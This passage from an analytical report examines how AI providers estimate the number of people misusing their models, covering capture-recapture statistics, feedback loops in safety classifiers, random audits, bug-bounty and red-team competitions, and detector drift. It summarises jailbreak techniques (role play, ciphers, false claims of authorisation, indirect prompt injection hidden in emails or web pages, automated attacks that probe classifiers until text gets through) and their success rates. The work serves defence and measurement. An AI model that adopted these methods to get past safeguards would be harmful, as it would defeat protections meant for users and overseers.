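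Differences in how easy people are to catch distort the estimate even when nothing else connects the lists. *Population Size Estimation with Many Lists and Heterogeneity* (2024) warns that ignoring these differences can bias the estimate in arbitrary ways. Suppose a second list caught the earlier 2,520 actors with the same three probabilities as the first. Each list would hold about 1,176 actors, with about 621 in common, and the formula would give 2,226, which is only 12% too low. But the skilled operators contribute almost nothing to that estimate. Each list would hold about six of them, with an expected overlap of 0.3. An analyst who tried to estimate their number separately would usually find no overlap, and the formula would require dividing by zero.

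### Actors whom a provider caught only once

A provider with a single list can instead use how often it has caught each actor to estimate how many it has missed. It has probably missed many if it has caught most of the actors on its list only once, and probably few if it has caught nearly all of them several times. *Estimating the size of a hidden finite set* (2018) cites earlier work that estimated the size of a criminal population from police records.

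The statistician Anne Chao derived a lower bound for the number missing:

unseen actors ≥ f₁² / (2 × f₂),

where f₁ is the number whom the provider caught exactly once and f₂ the number it caught exactly twice. To see why, suppose the provider catches each actor independently at an average rate of λ times per period. The chances of zero, one and two catches are then e^−λ, λe^−λ and λ²e^−λ/2. If all N actors have the same λ, substituting Ne^−λ times these factors into the formula gives exactly Ne^−λ, the expected number of unseen actors. If λ varies between actors, a standard result called the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality shows that the true number must be higher, which is why the formula gives a minimum.

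Under these assumptions, the provider in the worked example would have caught about 780 of its 1,176 actors once and 292 twice. The bound is 780² / (2 × 292), or about 1,042 unseen actors. The true number is 1,344, so the bound is quite good for a method that uses no planted accounts and no second list.

The method does much worse for the skilled operators. The provider would probably have caught each of the six in its logs only once, so the formula again divides by zero. A version designed for small counts, f₁(f₁ − 1) / (2(f₂ + 1)), gives a minimum of 15 missing operators, while the true number is 114.

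Linking errors can also push Chao's lower bound above the true number of actors. If the provider failed to connect the two catches for 97 of the 292 actors it had caught twice, each of those 97 would look like two actors caught once, and the bound would rise to about 2,430, far above the true number. Bans have a similar effect when they persuade people to stop, because someone who gives up after one ban can't be caught again. Chao's formula is therefore a reliable lower bound only when the linking is good and a catch doesn't much change what the actor does next.

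Further assumptions about the population can turn the minimum into an estimate. Pihur (2022) did this for Snapchat, whose users can report one another for offensive behaviour, in *A Stochastic Model for Estimating the Number of Offenders and Targets*. Some offenders never appear in the reports because none of their targets complain. Pihur assumed that the number of targets per offender follows a power law, so most offenders have very few targets and a handful have a great many. He also assumed that each target reports with the same average probability, p. His method fits the power law and p to the number of offenders with one report, two reports and so on, then calculates the share of offenders with none.

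Pihur acknowledges that the problem has no unique solution without such assumptions. He tested the method on simulated data, where it recovered the true totals well unless p was as low as 1%. But he generated the data from the same assumptions, so the test validates only the calculation. A model provider would find the assumptions harder to defend, because a skilled operator lowers the chance that any of their sessions attracts attention, and no single p would describe both that operator and a curious tester.

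### How a detector keeps finding the same types

All these methods assume that detection probabilities are fixed, but a provider changes them whenever it trains a new safety classifier on its log. Researchers call the underlying problem selective labels, meaning that a decision-maker learns the outcome only for the cases it selected. A provider learns what an account was doing only if someone investigates it, just as an employer sees how well people work only if it hires them.

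If the provider in the example treated everyone outside its log as harmless, it would train the classifier on six correctly labeled skilled operators and 114 mislabeled ones. The classifier would mostly learn to treat skilled operators as harmless. For curious testers, 60% of the labels would be correct.

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) shows mathematically how such a process can get worse over time. In its model, a police officer visits one of two areas each day. The chance of visiting an area equals its share of the crimes recorded so far, and any crime the officer discovers is added to the record. If a visit uncovers a crime 10% of the time in one area and 11% in the other, the officer eventually spends all their time in the second, because more visits produce more records, which lead to more visits. If the rates are equal, the officer's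 long-run division of time depends on chance and the initial records, so it doesn't show that the areas are the same.

The researchers also ran simulations with data from Oakland, California. In one comparison, the busier of two areas should have received 56.7% of the police but received all of them. Adding crimes that residents reported, which don't depend on where the officer goes, reduced the error but didn't remove it.

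A classifier can score every user at once, so the people who review its flags are a closer match for police officers. Their time is limited, and the next classifier is trained on what they find. If most past cases involved crude malware, the classifier ranks crude malware highly, reviewers spend their time on it, and the next training set contains even more of it. Tips from victims and other companies help, as residents' reports help police, but many victims never report an attack. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* cites a US Justice Department finding that only 15% of cybercrimes reach law enforcement.

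Deliberate searches have the same limitation. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity connected with institutions of adversarial states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. The search was a reasonable use of investigators' time, but Anthropic would have to search comparable institutions elsewhere just as thoroughly to learn whether worrying research is more common at the ones it searched.

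Ensign and colleagues found that the police system could estimate the true crime rates if it gave less weight to crimes from areas the officer visited often. If the officer spends 90% of their time in one area and 10% in the other, the system discards 90% of the crimes they discover in the first and 10% of those in the second. A provider could similarly weight each confirmed case by one divided by the chance that reviewers would have looked at that account. The method fails for any type of attacker whose chance of review is zero, because there are no confirmed cases to weight.

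### Random audits

A provider can give every account some chance of review by having reviewers examine accounts at random, regardless of the classifier's output. Ensign and colleagues note that a police officer who chose areas at random would learn their crime rates without creating a feedback loop. Random audits also supply training examples unlike those already in the log, and they let the provider estimate attackers' share of all users without relying on testers to imitate attackers.

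Random audits must cover many users to find rare attackers. If the provider has a million users, its 120 skilled operators are about one in 8,300. An audit of 10,000 users would include 1.2 of them on average, and 30% of such audits would include none. An audit of 100,000 users might find 12, which would put the true number between about 60 and 210, but few companies could have experts read that many accounts.

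Sampling more heavily where operators are more likely to be found, an approach Pinterest uses in its own audits, makes the audit more efficient. Suppose 50,000 users run AI agents against outside computer systems, and 100 of the 120 skilled operators are among them. A random audit of 5,000 of those users would find about ten operators, which gives an estimate of about 100 for the whole group. The other 20 operators are among the remaining 950,000 users, where an audit of the same size would probably find none. The provider would then have a good estimate of the number of operators in the first group, but only a loose upper limit for the second.

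Audits can correct for accounts that nobody read, but they still depend on reviewers recognising an attacker when they read the account. This type of attacker is so rare that even a few mistakes in every 10,000 users would outnumber the real cases. In biology, where Anthropic concluded that nobody can reliably identify intent, reviewers could read every message and still miss the attackers.

### Types that nobody has observed

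Google (2026) reported in February that it had not observed advanced persistent threat actors (well-resourced groups that often work for states) directly attacking frontier models or generative AI products. It had seen such groups use AI in their operations, and had seen private companies try to copy models. Anthropic's September report found no malicious cyber activity on its Fable and Mythos models.

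Zero catches set a limit on the number of attackers only if the provider knows its detection probability. The chance of catching none of N independent actors is (1 − d)^N. The largest N for which this chance is still at least 5% is a reasonable upper limit:

| Detection probability | Largest number of actors consistent with none caught |
|---|---|
| 60% | 3 |
| 30% | 8 |
| 5% | 58 |
| 0.6% | About 500 |
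| 0 | No limit |

"We have seen none" can therefore mean that there are at most a few or that there could be hundreds. For the invented provider, tests with planted accounts showed only that the probability of detecting a skilled operator was between 0.6% and 17%. If its log had contained no skilled operators, the provider could cautiously have concluded that there were fewer than about 500.

Prior beliefs matter more as detection gets weaker. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 50% chance that five groups of a certain type are using the model and a 50% chance that none are. If the provider catches 60% of such groups and has found none, the analyst should lower the probability that the groups are present to about 1%. If the provider catches 5%, the analyst should lower it only to about 44%.

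Even with a high probability of detection, analysts can't tell from the logs why a type of attacker is absent. Anthropic says strong safeguards greatly reduce what Fable and Mythos can do for an attacker, and it does not offer Mythos to the general public. Attackers may have tried Fable briefly and returned to a less guarded model, or never tried it at all. In either case, their absence would be weak evidence of how many attackers would use Fable if Anthropic relaxed its safeguards.

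The public record can also contain no cases when a provider's own log does. Anthropic believes that, until its September 2026 report, no private company had published evidence of people potentially misusing its platform to develop biological weapons. Anthropic had already banned accounts in several such cases in May. Before September, an outsider who inferred from the lack of published cases that nobody was attempting such work would have been misled.

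Some types of attacker are missing because nobody has thought to look for them. Goldstein and Sastry acknowledge that their framework reduces uncertainty only about misuses someone asks about. Planted accounts have the same limitation, since testers can't imitate a type of attacker nobody has thought of. A reviewer reading accounts chosen at random could still come across such an attacker.

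## What bug-bounty hunters and red teams reveal about real attackers

A provider that rarely catches skilled attackers can pay skilled people to attack its model and explain how they did it. The records from bug bounties and red teams are much more detailed than most abuse logs. But the people in these records volunteered, and the organisers chose the targets, set the rules and decided what to pay for.

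### Who takes part and what they get paid for

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a bounty that Anthropic ran through HackerOne, a company that manages such programmes. Participants looked for a universal jailbreak, a single way of prompting that gets detailed answers to nearly every harmful question in a field. The test had ten questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

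Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, choosing those a Claude model graded highest on effort, skill and ethics. They included academics, professional red-teamers and newcomers, and most had jailbroken models before. Screening for ethics makes sense in a programme about weapons, but it excludes the people an analyst most wants to learn about.

Governments and specialist organisations also supply testers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a paper on a later version of the same defence, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) thank the UK AI Security Institute, its American counterpart CAISI and the research organisation FAR.AI, as well as HackerOne.

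The Anthropic bounty paid up to $15,000 per report, depending on how many questions the jailbreak answered. An answer counted if it had at least half the detail that an unguarded model would give. Some participants earned credit by rewording questions to sound harmless, or by getting very long answers that happened to include the right terms. Sharma and colleagues concluded that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than the safeguards. Such answers would be of little use to a criminal, because they often left out information needed to carry out the task.

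| | Bounty hunters and competitors | Criminals |
|---|---|---|
| Incentive | A prize for passing a published test | Money, secrets or damage outside the model |
| Time | About 26 hours each in Anthropic's bounty | Months, in some cases |
| Domain knowledge | Often know jailbreaks better than the crime | Often know the crime better than jailbreaks |
| Fear of a ban | Little, since organisers expect blocked requests | A ban costs accounts and may expose other activity |
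| Disclosure | Have to explain the method to get paid | Have good reason to keep it secret |

Participants had less reason than real attackers to fear a ban. The organisers counted someone as active only after at least 15 queries and three blocks by the classifiers, behaviour that could prompt an investigation on an ordinary account. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Anthropic's post about the same work, says that in real use the company could monitor people who repeatedly set off its classifiers. Red-team transcripts therefore probably contain more open trial and error than a careful criminal would risk on one account.

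Paying for disclosure also affects who reports. Someone who could sell a jailbreak for more than $15,000, or who wanted to use it, had a reason not to submit it. A hunter who submits one mainly risks wasting time, because someone else may report it first or the organisers may reject the report.

### The main programmes

In February 2025, Anthropic let the public spend a week trying to make a guarded model answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The next month, the security company Gray Swan began a competition to make AI agents break their own rules in 44 simulated workplaces, with sponsors including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports the competition's results.

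A later Gray Swan competition covered only indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, file or web page that someone else's agent will read. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) analysed 41 scenarios from the competition in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*

| Programme | Participants | Effort | Successes | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
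| Anthropic bounty | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports | $95,000 paid |
| Anthropic demonstration | 339 | About 3,700 hours, over 300,000 chats | Four people passed all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 in prizes |
| Gray Swan, agents | Almost 2,000 | 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 | $171,800 prize pool |
| Gray Swan, indirect injection | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | $40,000 prize pool |

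Anthropic estimated the hours in the first row from usage logs and participants' own reports, with a 90% range of about 3,200 to 7,400.

The successes in the table aren't comparable. In Anthropic's programmes, full success meant getting through a whole set of questions, while a Gray Swan competitor succeeded by causing one forbidden action or answer. The two Gray Swan competitions also measured success differently. Indirect injections succeeded in 27.1% of sessions in the first, and 3.2% of attempts succeeded in the second. But most scenarios in the second also required the attacker to hide the attack from the agent's user, and the organisers counted every chat as an attempt.

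The second competition also made attacks easier in some ways than they would be in practice. Participants could read the conversation leading up to the attack and knew exactly which action to cause. The organisers also asked AI companies to switch off any separate filters. Dziemian and colleagues therefore describe their results as an upper limit on how vulnerable agents are to a single-turn attack, not as a measure of how often real attacks happen.

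Counting accounts can also miss attackers who use indirect injection, because the person who wrote the hidden instructions may never have used the model. The provider's log would then contain only the victim's account.

Anthropic announced cash prizes on the third day of its demonstration, and all four people who passed every question did so on the sixth or seventh day. The prizes may have attracted better jailbreakers, or people may just have needed several days. Anthropic did not run a comparison without prizes, so nobody can tell which mattered more.

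Anthropic has since opened a HackerOne programme for cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5, but its announcement gives no figures for participants, successful reports or payouts.

Gray Swan has repeated the indirect injection competition several times. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, lists rounds from late 2025 to August 2026. It also describes a new three-week bounty on agents as companies actually deploy them. The bounty should give a better idea of what an attacker could achieve against a real product, though the participants will still be people who chose to enter a contest.

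### How successes are spread among participants

Average scores describe these participants badly. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (2025) reports on a contest with 11 AI hacking tasks and 504 registered players. About 56% of them never solved a task, but of the 217 active players, more than half solved at least ten and about a third solved all 11.

In Anthropic's demonstration, four of the 339 participants, or about 1%, passed every question. Even that may overstate how common such skill is. 339 is also the number who passed the first question, so the total apparently leaves out anyone who failed it.

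A single person can also account for a large share of the successful attacks. Dziemian and colleagues found five groups of nearly identical attacks that worked in at least three scenarios. One participant wrote all 63 attacks in the largest group, which worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Three of the other groups also came from one person each. An analyst who counted attacks would treat that participant's template as 63 pieces of evidence about what attackers do. Counting each participant once per technique would avoid this.

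Participants with more successes aren't necessarily more skilled. In the same competition, the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts, so someone who tried ten times as often could expect many more successes. The first Gray Swan competition also paid for the number of successes, which encouraged people to reuse attacks that had worked. To compare skill, an analyst would need each participant's success rate on the same tasks after the same amount of time.

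### What students tried and what worked

In *Guarding the Guardrails*, Giarrusso, Sorokoletova and colleagues (2025) studied people with much less time. They gave 48 master's students in Rome two hours each to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The nine tasks included getting the model to produce biased statements, harmful information or a secret word. Of the students' 1,364 separate lines of conversation, 185 (13.6%) succeeded.

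The researchers labelled the techniques in each conversation:

| Technique | Conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role play or fiction | 696 (51%) | 15.1% |
| Giving the model conflicting goals | 624 (46%) | 11.9% |
| Distracting or overloading the model | 289 (21%) | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 250 (18%) | 14.4% |
| Planting false or harmful context | 198 (15%) | 17.2% |
| Encoding or disguising the text | 139 (10%) | 9.4% |
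| Claiming special privileges | 100 (7%) | 11.0% |
| Reusing machine-generated triggers | 51 (4%) | 23.5% |
| No technique | 110 (8%) | 6.4% |

Most conversations combined techniques, so the percentages add up to more than 100 and the success rates don't show how well each technique would work by itself.

Half the students' conversations used role play or fiction. The most successful method was to paste in triggers that earlier researchers had found by computer, but only 4% of conversations relied on these. If attackers choose similarly, a provider can't infer the most common techniques from a ranking of the most effective ones.

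The differences between techniques are less certain than they appear in the table. Only 13 conversations with encoded text succeeded, so the gap between encoding and role play could be due to chance. The tasks also varied in difficulty. Students succeeded in 48% of attempts to make the model break an arbitrary restriction, so any technique they used often on that task looks better than it is.

The study is useful evidence of what people try when they have two hours and no specialised tools. It is less useful for understanding attackers who spend weeks on a well-defended model.

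### Ciphers in bounty reports and plain requests in criminals' logs

Experienced red-teamers use quite different methods. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collects 28 jailbreaks, 19 of which use ciphers to disguise the request, the answer or both.

| Source | Jailbreaks | Using ciphers |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's bug bounty | 15 | 11 |
| Red-teaming organisations | 5 | 3 |
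| Published work | 8 | 5 |

By contrast, the attackers' logs that Cisco Talos recovered contained no sophisticated encoding.

Part of the contrast comes from how Zhu and colleagues chose their jailbreaks. They wanted to cover many techniques, so each cipher appears once no matter how many people used it. The 19 out of 28 is therefore a share of methods, while Talos described what a group of people did. Anthropic's bounty also rewarded people for getting past classifiers designed to detect dangerous content, and disguising the content is an obvious way to do that. The attackers in the Talos logs mostly wanted help with hacking and crime, and a false claim of authorisation was often enough to get it.

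Ciphers also make the model perform worse. Zhu and colleagues tested all 28 jailbreaks on harmless science questions, mostly in biology. Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its normal accuracy, while the more capable Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when it reasoned at length. In a preliminary test with Opus 4.6 as an agent, however, a subset of the jailbreaks reduced its performance by 40% on average. Someone who wants an agent to run hundreds of commands therefore has a good reason to avoid ciphers if simply lying to the model works.

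The students' low success rate with encoding may have a related cause. Zhu and colleagues found that weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode the text, and Minerva-7B is a small model. The same technique can therefore look useless or powerful depending on the target.

The Talos sample could also explain some of the difference, because more careful attackers may use ciphers without leaving logs for researchers to find. The sample is weak evidence about people seeking biological weapons, the subject many of the 28 jailbreaks were developed for. But no classifier selected these logs, so ciphers can't be absent because a classifier missed them.

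The most likely explanation is that attackers use the simplest method that works, and the two groups faced different obstacles. If so, an attacker's technique is weak evidence of who they are. A provider that trained its detectors mainly on bounty reports would also risk missing a thief who claims to be a security tester, because the detectors would be tuned to elaborate disguises.

Most of the 28 jailbreaks don't defeat Anthropic's current classifiers. The main exception is an automated attack that repeatedly tests the classifiers to find text that gets past them. It evaded them in 92–100% of tests on 25 harmful biology prompts and reduced the model's accuracy by less than 5%. A well-resourced attacker could therefore get past those classifiers and still receive good answers, but these results don't show whether any criminal has done so.

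### Reweighting a red team to resemble real attackers

An analyst who knows how a red team differs from real attackers can try to correct for it. Survey researchers do something similar when a sample contains too many old people and too few young ones. Each participant of type x gets the weight

w(x) = share of x among real attackers / share of x in the red team.

Suppose a provider has 200 red-teamers and wants to know what share of real attackers could get past a new safeguard. All the figures here are invented.

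| Type that the tester resembles | Red team | Real share | Weight | Testers who succeed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Curious testers | 60 (30%) | 60% | 2 | 3 (5%) |
| Routine criminals | 20 (10%) | 35% | 3.5 | 2 (10%) |
| Skilled operators | 120 (60%) | 5% | 0.083 | 48 (40%) |

In the red team, 53 of 200 people succeed, or 26.5%. Weighting each success gives

(2 × 3 + 3.5 × 2 + 0.083 × 48) / 200 = 8.5%.

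The unweighted result was three times too high because most of the testers resembled a rare type of attacker.

The correction makes the estimate less precise. The estimate for routine criminals, who make up 35% of attackers, is based on only 20 testers, two of whom succeeded. The group's true success rate could be from about 1% to 32%, which alone would put the total between about 5% and 16%. The 200 weighted testers provide about as much information as 82 unweighted ones, according to a standard formula for effective sample size, (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights).

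If the red team has nobody who resembles a routine criminal, the method fails because the weight would be 35% divided by zero. The analyst could drop that type and rescale the others, which gives 7.7%, but that figure describes only 65% of attackers. The other 35% could all fail or all succeed, so the true total could be anywhere from 5% to 40%.

Every type of attacker in the population must have some chance of appearing in the sample, a requirement statisticians call overlap, or positivity. Bug bounties can violate it by design. A programme that screens applicants for ethics tries to exclude criminals, and a state's hackers are unlikely to hand over a jailbreak they intend to use. Recruiting more people the same way would make the estimates for types already in the sample more precise, but it wouldn't add the missing ones.

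Besides overlapping with real attackers, testers have to behave like the ones they resemble. A professional hacker who enters a contest may have the same knowledge as a criminal but stop once the prize is secure. Estimates based on planted accounts also depend on this similarity in behavior. The analyst can divide people into narrower types, for example by time spent or use of other AI models, but each type then contains fewer testers.

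Reweighting also can't show how common each type of attacker is, because those shares are assumptions that go into the calculation. They have to come from a corrected abuse log, random audits or some other source, and any mistake in them carries over into the result.

### When testers are more or less capable than attackers

Reweighting by skill matters more if a small difference in ability greatly changes the chance of success. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) measured how success changes with ability, using language models as attackers. They removed the safety training from 22 models and had them attack up to 29 others, for more than 600 attacker-target pairs. The attackers used four methods that imitate human jailbreakers, such as role play and gradual escalation. A harmful request counted as successful if any of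 up to 25 attempts worked.

They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge and reasoning, to measure capability. More capable attackers succeeded more often, and success fell sharply once the target was more capable than the attacker. The researchers defined the capability gap as

gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score),

where logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p)). The typical relationship across targets was

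logit(success rate) = 1.73 × gap − 0.79.

When the attacker and the target model are equally capable, the gap is zero and the formula predicts a success rate of about 31%. Panfilov and colleagues assumed that a human red-teamer would score 89.8%. The table compares that red-teamer with an invented novice who would score 60%.

| Attacker | Target scores 85% | Target scores 95% |
|---|---|---|
| Red-teamer (89.8%) | 49% | 11% |
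| Novice (60%) | 4% | 0.6% |

A provider that used the red-teamer's success rate to estimate the novice's would overestimate it 11-fold against the weaker target and 19-fold against the stronger one. Therefore, if the formula holds for people, a correction that worked for last year's model would be wrong for this year's.

A human red team that doesn't use AI models to develop attacks could also underestimate what a novice can do. Someone with little skill can have a capable open-weight model write the jailbreaks, and the model's ability may then matter more than the person's. Some participants in Anthropic's bounty already used other models to develop attacks.

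The forecast for people is much less certain than the results for models. A general knowledge test is only a rough measure of the ability to jailbreak a model. The attacking models' success tracked their scores in social sciences, including psychology, most closely, which suggests that persuasion may matter more than technical knowledge. People can also learn from one successful attack and adapt it to the next problem, which the four automated methods may not capture. Safety training also matters separately from capability, since four early Llama models resisted attacks much better than their scores predicted.

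Evidence from human competitors only weakly supports the relationship. In the indirect injection competition, more capable models were somewhat harder to attack (r = −0.31), but with only 13 models this could easily be chance. Both Gray Swan studies found large differences in robustness between similarly capable models. The competitions did not measure participants' own capability, so their results can't directly test the effect of the capability gap. Still, they are a reason to check the formula before applying it to human testers.

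Bug bounties and red teams are better at showing which attacks are possible than how common they are. A single reproducible jailbreak shows that a safeguard can fail, even if the person who found it is nothing like a criminal. Failing to find one is weaker evidence that the safeguard holds, because someone with more time, a better model or a different idea might succeed. A provider can't learn from either result how many attackers have the skill to use such a jailbreak, or would bother to.

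## How attackers change over time and in response to defences

Detection probabilities and success rates describe the attackers, models and safeguards of a particular period. If the abuse log looks different six months later, the provider has to work out which of four things happened:

- New people started attacking the model.
- The same people changed their methods.
- The provider became better or worse at detecting some types of attacker.
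- Some attackers left for other models.

Mistakes in linking accounts can make one cause of change look like another. Suppose a provider bans a scam crew's accounts and doesn't link them to the new accounts the crew opens. The log then appears to show one group leaving and another arriving, even though both sets of accounts belong to the same crew.

### The rise in higher-risk accounts

In Guru and colleagues' study of 832 banned accounts, the share with at least a medium risk score rose from 33.5% in one half-year to 56.1% in the next. Suppose, for simplicity, that the first half-year had 1,000 accounts. Any of the four causes could explain the whole rise:

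| Cause acting alone | What would have to happen | Higher-risk | Low-risk | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (First half-year) | | 335 | 665 | 1,000 |
| New people | 515 more higher-risk actors arrive | 850 | 665 | 1,515 |
| New methods | 226 low-risk actors (34%) take up riskier activity | 561 | 439 | 1,000 |
| Better detection | Higher-risk actors become 2.5 times as likely to enter the log | 850 | 665 | 1,515 |
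| Departures | 403 low-risk actors (61%) leave | 335 | 262 | 597 |

The totals distinguish some of these explanations, but they can't separate new arrivals from better detection, because both produce the same figures. They are also of little use in this study, because the number of accounts depends partly on how thoroughly investigators documented them.

The detection explanation doesn't require a technical breakthrough, because only the relative chance of entering the log matters. If investigators spent more time on serious cases and less on petty ones, higher-risk actors might become 50% more likely to enter the log and low-risk actors 40% less likely. That would multiply the ratio of their chances by 1.5 / 0.6 = 2.5.

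A change in scoring could have the same effect. The risk score depends partly on how much the model could contribute to the harm, so the same person might score higher after switching to a more capable model. If the scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points (an invented figure), adding about six points to every account would raise the share above a fixed threshold from 33.5% to 56.1%.

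Guru and colleagues see signs that the attackers themselves changed. In the second half-year, attempts to list the accounts on a victim's system became 8.9% more common, and automated data theft 6.2% more common. Development of malware and other tools fell by 12%, and phishing by 8.6%. The researchers conclude that more people with low or moderate skill were using the model inside networks they had already entered.

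These changes fit that explanation, but they would also appear if Anthropic had become better at noticing activity inside networks. The changes are small compared with the rise in higher-risk accounts, and the median number of techniques stayed at 16. Guru and colleagues also say that the number of attackers is growing, but a rising share can't establish that. In the last row of the table, the share rises even though the number of attackers falls by 40%.

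Some of the rise is probably real, because Google's reports, which draw partly on break-ins that Google investigated for victims, describe a similar move towards using AI in live attacks. The published data can't show how much of the rise is real.

### Data that would separate the explanations

A provider could apply its current detector and scoring rules to the conversations from the first half-year. If this raised that period's share of higher-risk accounts from 33.5% to about 50%, most of the apparent change would have come from detection and scoring. This only works for conversations the provider kept. Running planted accounts of the same design in both periods would measure the change in detection directly.

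To separate new people from new methods, the analyst has to link actors across the two periods. Suppose that returning actors make up 30% of the second half-year's accounts, that 33.5% of them were higher-risk before, and that 40% are now. Among newcomers, the share is 63%. Together they give

0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 63% = 56.1%.

Changes among returning actors then account for only about two of the 22.6 percentage points, and newcomers account for the rest. But every account in this study ended in a ban, so the returning actors would all be people who came back after being banned. They may be unusually persistent, and some of the apparent newcomers may be returning actors whom the provider failed to recognise.

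Departures are the hardest to measure because the provider needs outside information, such as another company's indicators or chat logs recovered from attackers' computers.

### How fast a fixed detector goes out of date

An old detector may miss methods that nobody used when its developers trained it, which is a problem for an analyst who wants to keep one detector unchanged for years so that its counts stay comparable. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, measured how quickly detectors start to miss new methods, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023.

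| Source | Contribution | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakChat, a site where people shared jailbreaks and voted on them | 3,000 jailbreak prompts | Drew ten a day from 76 different jailbreaks |
| JailbreakHub, a collection from Discord, Reddit and other sites | About 900 jailbreaks | Relabelled the collection and discarded most of it |
| WildChat, conversations with a public chatbot | 19,650 harmless requests | Found 54 hidden jailbreaks and relabelled them |

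A detector was trained on the first month of data and left unchanged. Its miss rate rose from 0.2% to 5.5% in nine months, with false alarms held at 0.1% of harmless requests. A provider that still assumed a miss rate of 0.2% would underestimate the number of jailbreaks by only about 5%, which is minor compared with the other errors in such estimates. But the missed jailbreaks probably mostly use new methods, so the provider would be slow to notice people who adopt those methods early.

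The speed of this change depends partly on the researchers' assumptions about how people choose jailbreaks. Votes show which jailbreaks people liked, but not how often anyone used them, so the researchers simulated two kinds of user. Novices chose jailbreaks in proportion to the total votes each jailbreak had received, and experienced users chose those that were gaining votes fastest. Each kind made about half the choices. Since older jailbreaks had more time to collect votes, the simulated novices may have made the mix of jailbreaks appear to change more slowly than it really did. The researchers also attached harmful questions to most of the jailbreaks at random, so the data contain almost no information about what attackers wanted.

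Piet and colleagues updated a second detector weekly by self-training. Each week, the detector labelled the new prompts, and the researchers retrained it as if those labels were correct. Over the whole period, it missed 0.3% of jailbreaks, compared with 4.2% for the unchanged detector. Self-training worked as well as retraining with correct labels for every prompt.

Self-training needs enough correct labels at the start and frequent retraining. When the researchers began with one week of correct labels instead of a month, and retrained monthly, the detector missed 4.4% of jailbreaks at a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, while the unchanged detector missed 4.5%. Self-training also fails when attacks change suddenly, because a detector that labels a new kind of attack as harmless is then trained on that wrong label. The detector retrained weekly caught only 10% and 14% of successful jailbreaks from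 two automated methods that weren't in its data.

For these cases, the researchers built a system called active monitoring, which looks at what a jailbreak does instead of how it is worded:

1. It selects prompts that produced a harmful answer.
2. A language model separates the possible jailbreak from the harmful question.
3. The system combines the jailbreak with ten other harmful questions, each about a different kind of harm, and sends them to a small model.
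4. If the answers contain at least five kinds of harm, it labels the prompt a jailbreak.

Active monitoring caught 51% and 79% of the successful automated jailbreaks. It also flagged 1% of harmless requests, so Piet and colleagues suggest using it to find possible new threats for analysts to check. It works poorly for counting attackers because it misses anyone whose attempts failed.

The study assumes that attackers don't know about the detector or don't adapt to it. The people who wrote these jailbreaks in 2023 were trying to get past the models' own safety training. The rise to 5.5% therefore measures how jailbreaks changed for other reasons, and a detector that attackers were trying to beat could go out of date much faster.

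Creo and colleagues found much less change over time among users in WildChat conversations. The toxicity and complexity of users' messages stayed about the same, while the models' answers became less toxic in June 2023, which the researchers attribute to model updates. They counted a jailbreak as successful only when both the user's and the model's text was toxic, so the number of logged successes could have fallen even though users were trying just as hard. Their findings are compatible with those of Piet and colleagues, because people can replace one jailbreak with another that is equally long and complicated.

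### Newer evidence of change

*Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how the Chinese company Sangfor updates a commercial safety classifier. Previously, staff took a few days to two weeks to deal with a new threat, and managed three or four threats a month. An automated system now writes training examples, retrains the classifier and tests it in 16 to 24 hours, with about two hours of human work. In its first two months, the system dealt with 14 of 15 new threats without staff taking over.

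Sangfor's rate of completed updates therefore roughly doubled. An analyst who used that rate to measure how fast attackers invent new methods could conclude that attackers had become twice as inventive, when Sangfor had only become faster at responding.

The system can also find new kinds of harmful content in live traffic. It looks for conversations unlike its training data and alerts staff once at least 30 of them form a group. This should catch a method that many people copy, but a careful attacker working alone would probably never trigger an alert. Sangfor relies on customers, red teams, research papers and online forums to learn about new jailbreak techniques, because Ming and colleagues consider automatic detection unreliable.

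Ordinary users' behaviour also changes, especially when a provider adds new features. *OpenEvoShield* (2026) tested detectors in a system of several AI agents, some of which received new tools while an attacker was also changing its behaviour. A detector that tracked the two changes separately kept false alarms below 4.2%, compared with 18.3% for one that treated them as a single change. A provider that launches a new coding tool could similarly mistake unusual but harmless requests for those of new attackers.

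Some changes are only shifts in how often known attacks are used. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) proposes a detector that ignores such shifts and raises an alarm only when a stream of prompts contains a new kind of attack. A "source" here is a family of jailbreaks, not a person, so an alarm doesn't show whether the attacker is new or an old one using a new method.

None of this shows how well a detector does against someone who is trying to beat it. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) tested two automated attacks that revise their prompts after each failure:

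| Attack | No defence | Llama Guard 3 | SafeHarbor |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN-Turbo | 98% | 97.9% | 93.4% |
| X-Teaming | 50% | 39.9% | 35.2% |

The figures are success rates. The defences stayed the same throughout and stopped between 0.1% and 30% of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. Real attackers may succeed less often, since a provider can ban an account after repeated failures and these programs faced no bans. Still, we can't assume that Piet and colleagues' low miss rates apply to attackers who adapt.

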